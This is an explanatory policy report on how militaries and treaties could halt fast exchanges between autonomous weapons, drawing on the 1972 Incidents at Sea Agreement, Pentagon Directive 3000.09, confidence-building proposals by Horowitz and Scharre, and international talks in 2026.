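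Verification may be the hardest problem for a treaty. The chemical weapons precedent is of limited help because it relies on inspectors who can visit a factory, take samples and watch workers destroy a stockpile. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation account, many autonomous systems are software with no physical form, which makes arms control much harder than it is for nuclear weapons. States would also be reluctant to show rivals their targeting code, since it could reveal how to defeat the weapon.

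Mishra and colleagues want arms control agreements to require AI whose decisions people can understand, because a state that adopted it alone might fear falling behind. Such a requirement would help inspectors understand a system but would not prove that weapons in the field run the same software. Rivals could watch each other's weapons halt in a demonstration, or put the breaker in a sealed physical switch that inspectors could examine without reading code. Either method would show only how the inspected weapons worked that day, and a state preparing for war would have a strong incentive to bypass the breaker.

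### A halt that a military imposes on itself

Most of these difficulties come from trying to stop both sides. A military that limits only its own weapons needs no treaty or inspectors, and it can count its own shots accurately. The US Defense Department already calls for ways to deactivate its AI systems. Mishra and colleagues describe automated warning systems that can pause an attack when they detect a risk to civilians.

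Such a limit can work well against an enemy that only reacts. Suppose one patrol in the worked example never fires more than 10 shots in a reply, while the other still answers with 1.5 times what it receives. The second patrol then never fires more than 15, so the exchange stays below the 20-shot threshold even though the first patrol keeps firing.

An enemy may also exploit restraint. In the RAND game, the United States and Japan kept people in charge of most decisions and relied heavily on uncrewed forces, which made escalation less likely but gave China the initiative. GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game against the other models because of its restraint. A ceiling on fire is safer than a full halt against such an enemy because it lets forces respond to some extent, but a ceiling low enough to contain a skirmish would be far too low for a war. Commanders would need to be able to lift it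 and would probably do so early.

Such a limit is therefore most useful during peacetime patrols and in the opening minutes of a crisis, when neither government wants to fight. Two rivals could each set a limit and tell the other about it without agreeing on a metric or opening their software to inspection. However, each could rely only on the other's word and its record in earlier incidents.

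## What states have agreed and what they have refused

Rival militaries can sometimes agree on how to behave near each other even when they agree on little else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. The agreement is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the risk of accidental war without limiting arms. In the *Harvard International Review* interview *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre suggested it as a model for autonomous systems.

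### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped each other at sea, and aircraft from both sides made threatening passes. The United States proposed talks in 1968, the Soviet Union accepted in 1970, and they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1972.

According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, ships had to avoid collisions, stay out of the other side's formations, keep a safe distance from vessels they were watching and use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together. They could not launch objects toward the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges, and neither ships nor aircraft could stage mock attacks. Each side normally gave three to five days' notice of anything likely to endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met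 every year to review how the agreement was working. The agreement did not limit the number or type of weapons.

*Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) lists aiming guns, missile launchers and torpedo tubes among the acts forbidden by the ban on mock attacks. The ban removed a dangerous ambiguity, because a captain who sees another ship's guns turn toward them has very little time to work out whether it is a bluff. Captains rarely face that decision if both navies have given up bluffing.

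John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) recounts his 1983 assessment that when the Americans noticed a pattern of Soviet harassment, they raised it at the next annual review, "and those practices stopped". The Americans in turn changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. Lehman was hardly a neutral judge, and relations between the two countries had changed for many other reasons, so the Incidents at Sea agreement may not account for all of the improvement.

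Privacy probably helped. Naval staffs negotiated the agreement in two nine-day sessions, away from political attention, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. A U.S. Naval Institute article describes how the US Navy quietly documented violations and stamped papers for the annual reviews "for US-USSR eyes only". At one review, a Soviet admiral admitted that a Soviet pilot had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished, which would have been much harder to say in public.

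The reviews also continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of repeated Soviet violations around the USS *Harlan County*, a landing ship sent to watch exercises in the Barents Sea. Navy leaders considered postponing the review due in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review was the place to seek redress, and the American delegation went to Moscow on schedule.

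The agreement set no fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft. The Soviets wanted them, but the Americans insisted on general standards of conduct. Another article from the U.S. Naval Institute describes close passes that continued decades later, including one in November 2017 when a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane over the Black Sea. The lack of fixed distances matters more for machines than for people, because a pilot can make some sense of an instruction to use "the greatest caution and prudence", while a drone's software needs something closer to a number. An agreement for autonomous systems would probably need the fixed distances that the US Navy rejected. Radar and satellite positioning now make such distances easy to measure.

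### An agreement for autonomous systems

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Scharre adapted the idea in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021). They listed confidence-building measures as preliminary ideas for discussion and did not endorse any particular one.

The most relevant proposal, an "international autonomous incidents agreement", would set rules for how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles behave around another country's forces. States could also give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas and set up a hotline to handle incidents in real time.

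Besides the 1972 agreement, Horowitz and Scharre cite prize law, which began in the 12th century and regulated how ships treated each other in wartime. It covered, for example, which ships a captain could attack and how to keep captured crews safe. States needed these rules because captains out of contact at sea had to act on their own, much like a drone that has lost its communications link.

An agreement on how weapons behave avoids some of the difficulty of inspecting their software. Other countries can see whether a drone keeps its distance or holds its fire without seeing its code, but a later software update could change how it behaves.

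The measures would differ greatly in their value once machines had started firing:

| Measure | Likely effect in a fast exchange |
|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour, such as "shoot second" | Can work at machine speed if militaries build them into the software |
| Notice of deployments | Makes a surprise encounter less likely, but does nothing once firing starts |
| Military hotline | Too slow to stop an exchange lasting seconds, but may keep it from spreading |
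| Markings that show how autonomous a system is | May help the other side judge whether a person ordered the first shot |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Prevents the encounter, if both sides stay out |
| Human control of nuclear launches | Doesn't stop the exchange, but prevents it from automatically triggering a nuclear strike |

Of the remedies that rely on people, the hotline is the most clearly too slow. In the worked example of two robot patrols, the exchange reached the circuit breaker's threshold in 80 seconds, when two duty officers might still be working out what had happened. Horowitz and Scharre warn that even if the officers agreed to stop, drones that had lost contact could keep fighting and undermine the truce.

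A hotline could still help governments interpret an incident. Horowitz and Scharre point out that a country may not know whether a drone attack on its forces was a deliberate signal or an accident. A prompt explanation might prevent a larger response if the attacked country believed it.

Markings are also hard to trust. A military could use paint, lights or radio broadcasts to show how much autonomy a drone has, but nothing would force it to tell the truth. Even accurate markings could mislead, because many systems have several modes. Operators have sometimes misunderstood their own automated weapons, and an opponent watching from a distance would know much less.

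Closed areas would be the most reliable measure if states accepted them. However, the places where patrols are most likely to clash are often claimed by both countries, and either might fear that keeping its drones out would weaken its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think closed areas would work best where the countries already acknowledge a dispute and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

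### Whether states would keep to the rules

Some rules largely enforce themselves. An army that kills soldiers who surrender gives its enemies a reason to fight to the death, so it has an interest in accepting surrender. Horowitz and Scharre would like rules for autonomous systems to work this way. They suggest that a country could simply announce that its drones will return fire if attacked. The result could be stable if every country did this, followed the "shoot second" rule, and kept its return fire proportionate.

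Such rules can fail, as one did with submarines. Under prize law, a submarine had to surface before acting against a merchant ship, which exposed it to attack. The advantage of ignoring the rule was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed in the First World War. States could be similarly tempted to break a rule that drones must wait to be shot at, if waiting often meant losing the drone.

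Agreements can also limit a clash that they fail to prevent. India and China had several confidence-building measures along their disputed Himalayan border when their troops fought there in 2020. Both sides generally avoided firearms, in line with agreements from 1996 and 2005, and Horowitz and Scharre think this probably reduced deaths. The agreements worked somewhat like a cap on firepower, since the troops kept fighting but did not use their most dangerous weapons. The soldiers had time to notice the fight getting worse and could choose to keep to the limit, whereas an autonomous patrol would need the limit programmed in beforehand.

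The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. They signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, yet incidents continued. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues against copying the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement, partly because the United States and China interpret the law of the sea in incompatible ways. Washington and Moscow, by contrast, had both wanted free navigation. But in 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, cited the 1972 agreement when he called for confidence-building measures that would cover military AI.

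Horowitz repeated the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), after two years as a Pentagon official working on emerging weapons. This version focuses on sharing information about autonomous systems, especially deployed ones. Horowitz argues that it is hard to convince a rival that a software failure was an accident, and that regularly sharing information would make the explanation more believable. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and acknowledges that it might reveal military capabilities. He thinks the 1972 original reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

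### What the existing rules would stop

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), includes something close to a circuit breaker for a single weapon. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

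The directive requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the period and area its commander intends. If the weapon can't do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. In notes on the directive, Scharre (CNAS, 2023) observed that the limit on area was new, as the earlier version mentioned only time. Scharre also observed that the Pentagon had softened the requirement by replacing "ensure" with "provide sufficient confidence".

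This clause resembles the "human circuit breakers" that Scharre later supported, because the weapon cannot exceed its limits without a person's help. But time and area are poor measures of escalation. A drone allowed to patrol a ten-kilometre square for an hour could fire all its ammunition in the first two minutes without breaking either limit. The directive allows for other operational limits, so a commander could also cap the number of shots, but it does not require a cap.

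Another clause requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate" AI systems that show unintended behaviour. This would help with errors like those of the Patriot batteries in Iraq, but less in a flash war, where every weapon may be working as intended. The directive also requires testers to look for unexpected emergent behaviour, but they can't test an American weapon against an enemy's secret software.

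The directive also has looser rules for some of the most relevant systems. New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships or drones are exempt from this review if they target equipment rather than people. That exemption could cover the defences of two drone patrols that meet at a border, though the limits on time and area would still apply. In urgent cases, the deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for other weapons.

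The directive does not cover autonomous cyber tools, although conflict is likely to reach machine speed first in cyberspace. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre compares Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges, with the Russian worm NotPetya. Both spread well beyond their targets, but Stuxnet's designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage, while NotPetya had none and caused $10 billion in damage. The comparison supports the idea that one side can limit its own software, though neither case was an exchange between two automated attackers.

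The United States promoted similar principles abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* reproduces the text launched in February 2023. The declaration calls on states to design military AI so that they can disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Its wording is almost the same as the Pentagon directive's and has the same weakness, since each state judges and stops only its own systems.

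The declaration is not legally binding. Thirty-two states had endorsed it by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and Horowitz puts the total at 60 in 2026. An endorsement may encourage a military to build an off switch, but it doesn't show a rival when that military will use it.

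The narrowest commitment covers only nuclear weapons. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of these weapons. Before China agreed, Scharre had called this a very low bar for agreement and noted that neither China nor Russia had publicly met it. The commitment could keep a fast conventional conflict from automatically becoming a nuclear one, but it would not slow the conventional conflict or give leaders more time to decide.

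### The nearest thing to a mutual halt

None of these three texts would make both sides stop. An older agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in June 1989, comes closer. The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1990) applies to forces operating near each other in peacetime and obliges both countries to end any resulting incident quickly, without the threat or use of force.

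Under the agreement's rules on lasers, for example, troops who believe that the other side is using a laser that could harm them must immediately try to make contact and ask it to stop. The other side must then investigate and, if it finds that its laser could cause harm, turn it off. A similar procedure covers interference with the networks that commanders use to control their forces. The agreement specifies radio frequencies for these contacts, and signals to use if the radio fails.

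The two militaries accepted a duty to stop a dangerous activity when the other side complained, without needing a shared measure of escalation or a central authority. But the procedure halts only the harmful activity, and because people have to make the complaint, investigate it and act on it, it would be far too slow for an exchange of fire between machines. An automated version might let a drone broadcast an agreed signal that made nearby drones on both sides hold fire. Each military would then have to trust the other not to send the signal just before attacking.

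### The case for speed

Militaries have strong reasons to resist anything that slows their weapons. One of the main attractions of military AI is acting faster than an opponent can react, and a military that waits for better decisions may lose before it can make them. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, asked how the United States would respond if a competitor built "Terminators" that made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

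The argument is hard to dispute for some defensive weapons. In Scharre's example, a vehicle protecting itself against a rocket-propelled grenade would fire too late if it waited for a person to press a button. He expects defenders against drone swarms to need more autonomy too.

The Pentagon's AI strategy, issued in January 2026, applies the argument to the whole department. It treats military AI as a race and accepts the risks of imperfectly aligned systems on the grounds that moving too slowly is riskier. Scharre thinks the strategy "rightly focuses on speed" but wants the processes for checking AI's reliability to catch up. He thinks slow purchasing and resistance to change hold back military AI far more than ethical rules do.

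A military can adopt AI quickly without letting it fight quickly. It could buy new systems within months and still require them to pause for human review after a certain number of shots. But hurried adoption leaves less time to test how weapons behave around an enemy's. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2021 of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country cuts testing because it expects its rivals to do the same.

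It is unclear whether the Pentagon has amended Directive 3000.09 to suit the new strategy. The 2023 version was still current in May 2025.

### What states decided in 2026

The United States launched its Political Declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China, whose forces are at the centre of many flash war scenarios, both declined to sign the joint declaration at the REAIM summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine.

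At talks in Geneva in November, governments agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* by The Science Diplomat (November 2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

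About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International. Stanciuc reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028. Rules on human oversight could make a flash war less likely if the major military powers accepted them, but they would not by themselves give two warring sides a way to stop together.

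The Pentagon plans to unite the military's drone efforts under a single command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (DefenseScoop, December 2026). The target date for it to begin operating, set in an internal memo of 30 November, is 1 October 2027. A single command could make it easier to give all American drones the same limits on fire and to negotiate rules with a foreign counterpart, but it could also spread the same software, and the same mistakes, across many more weapons.
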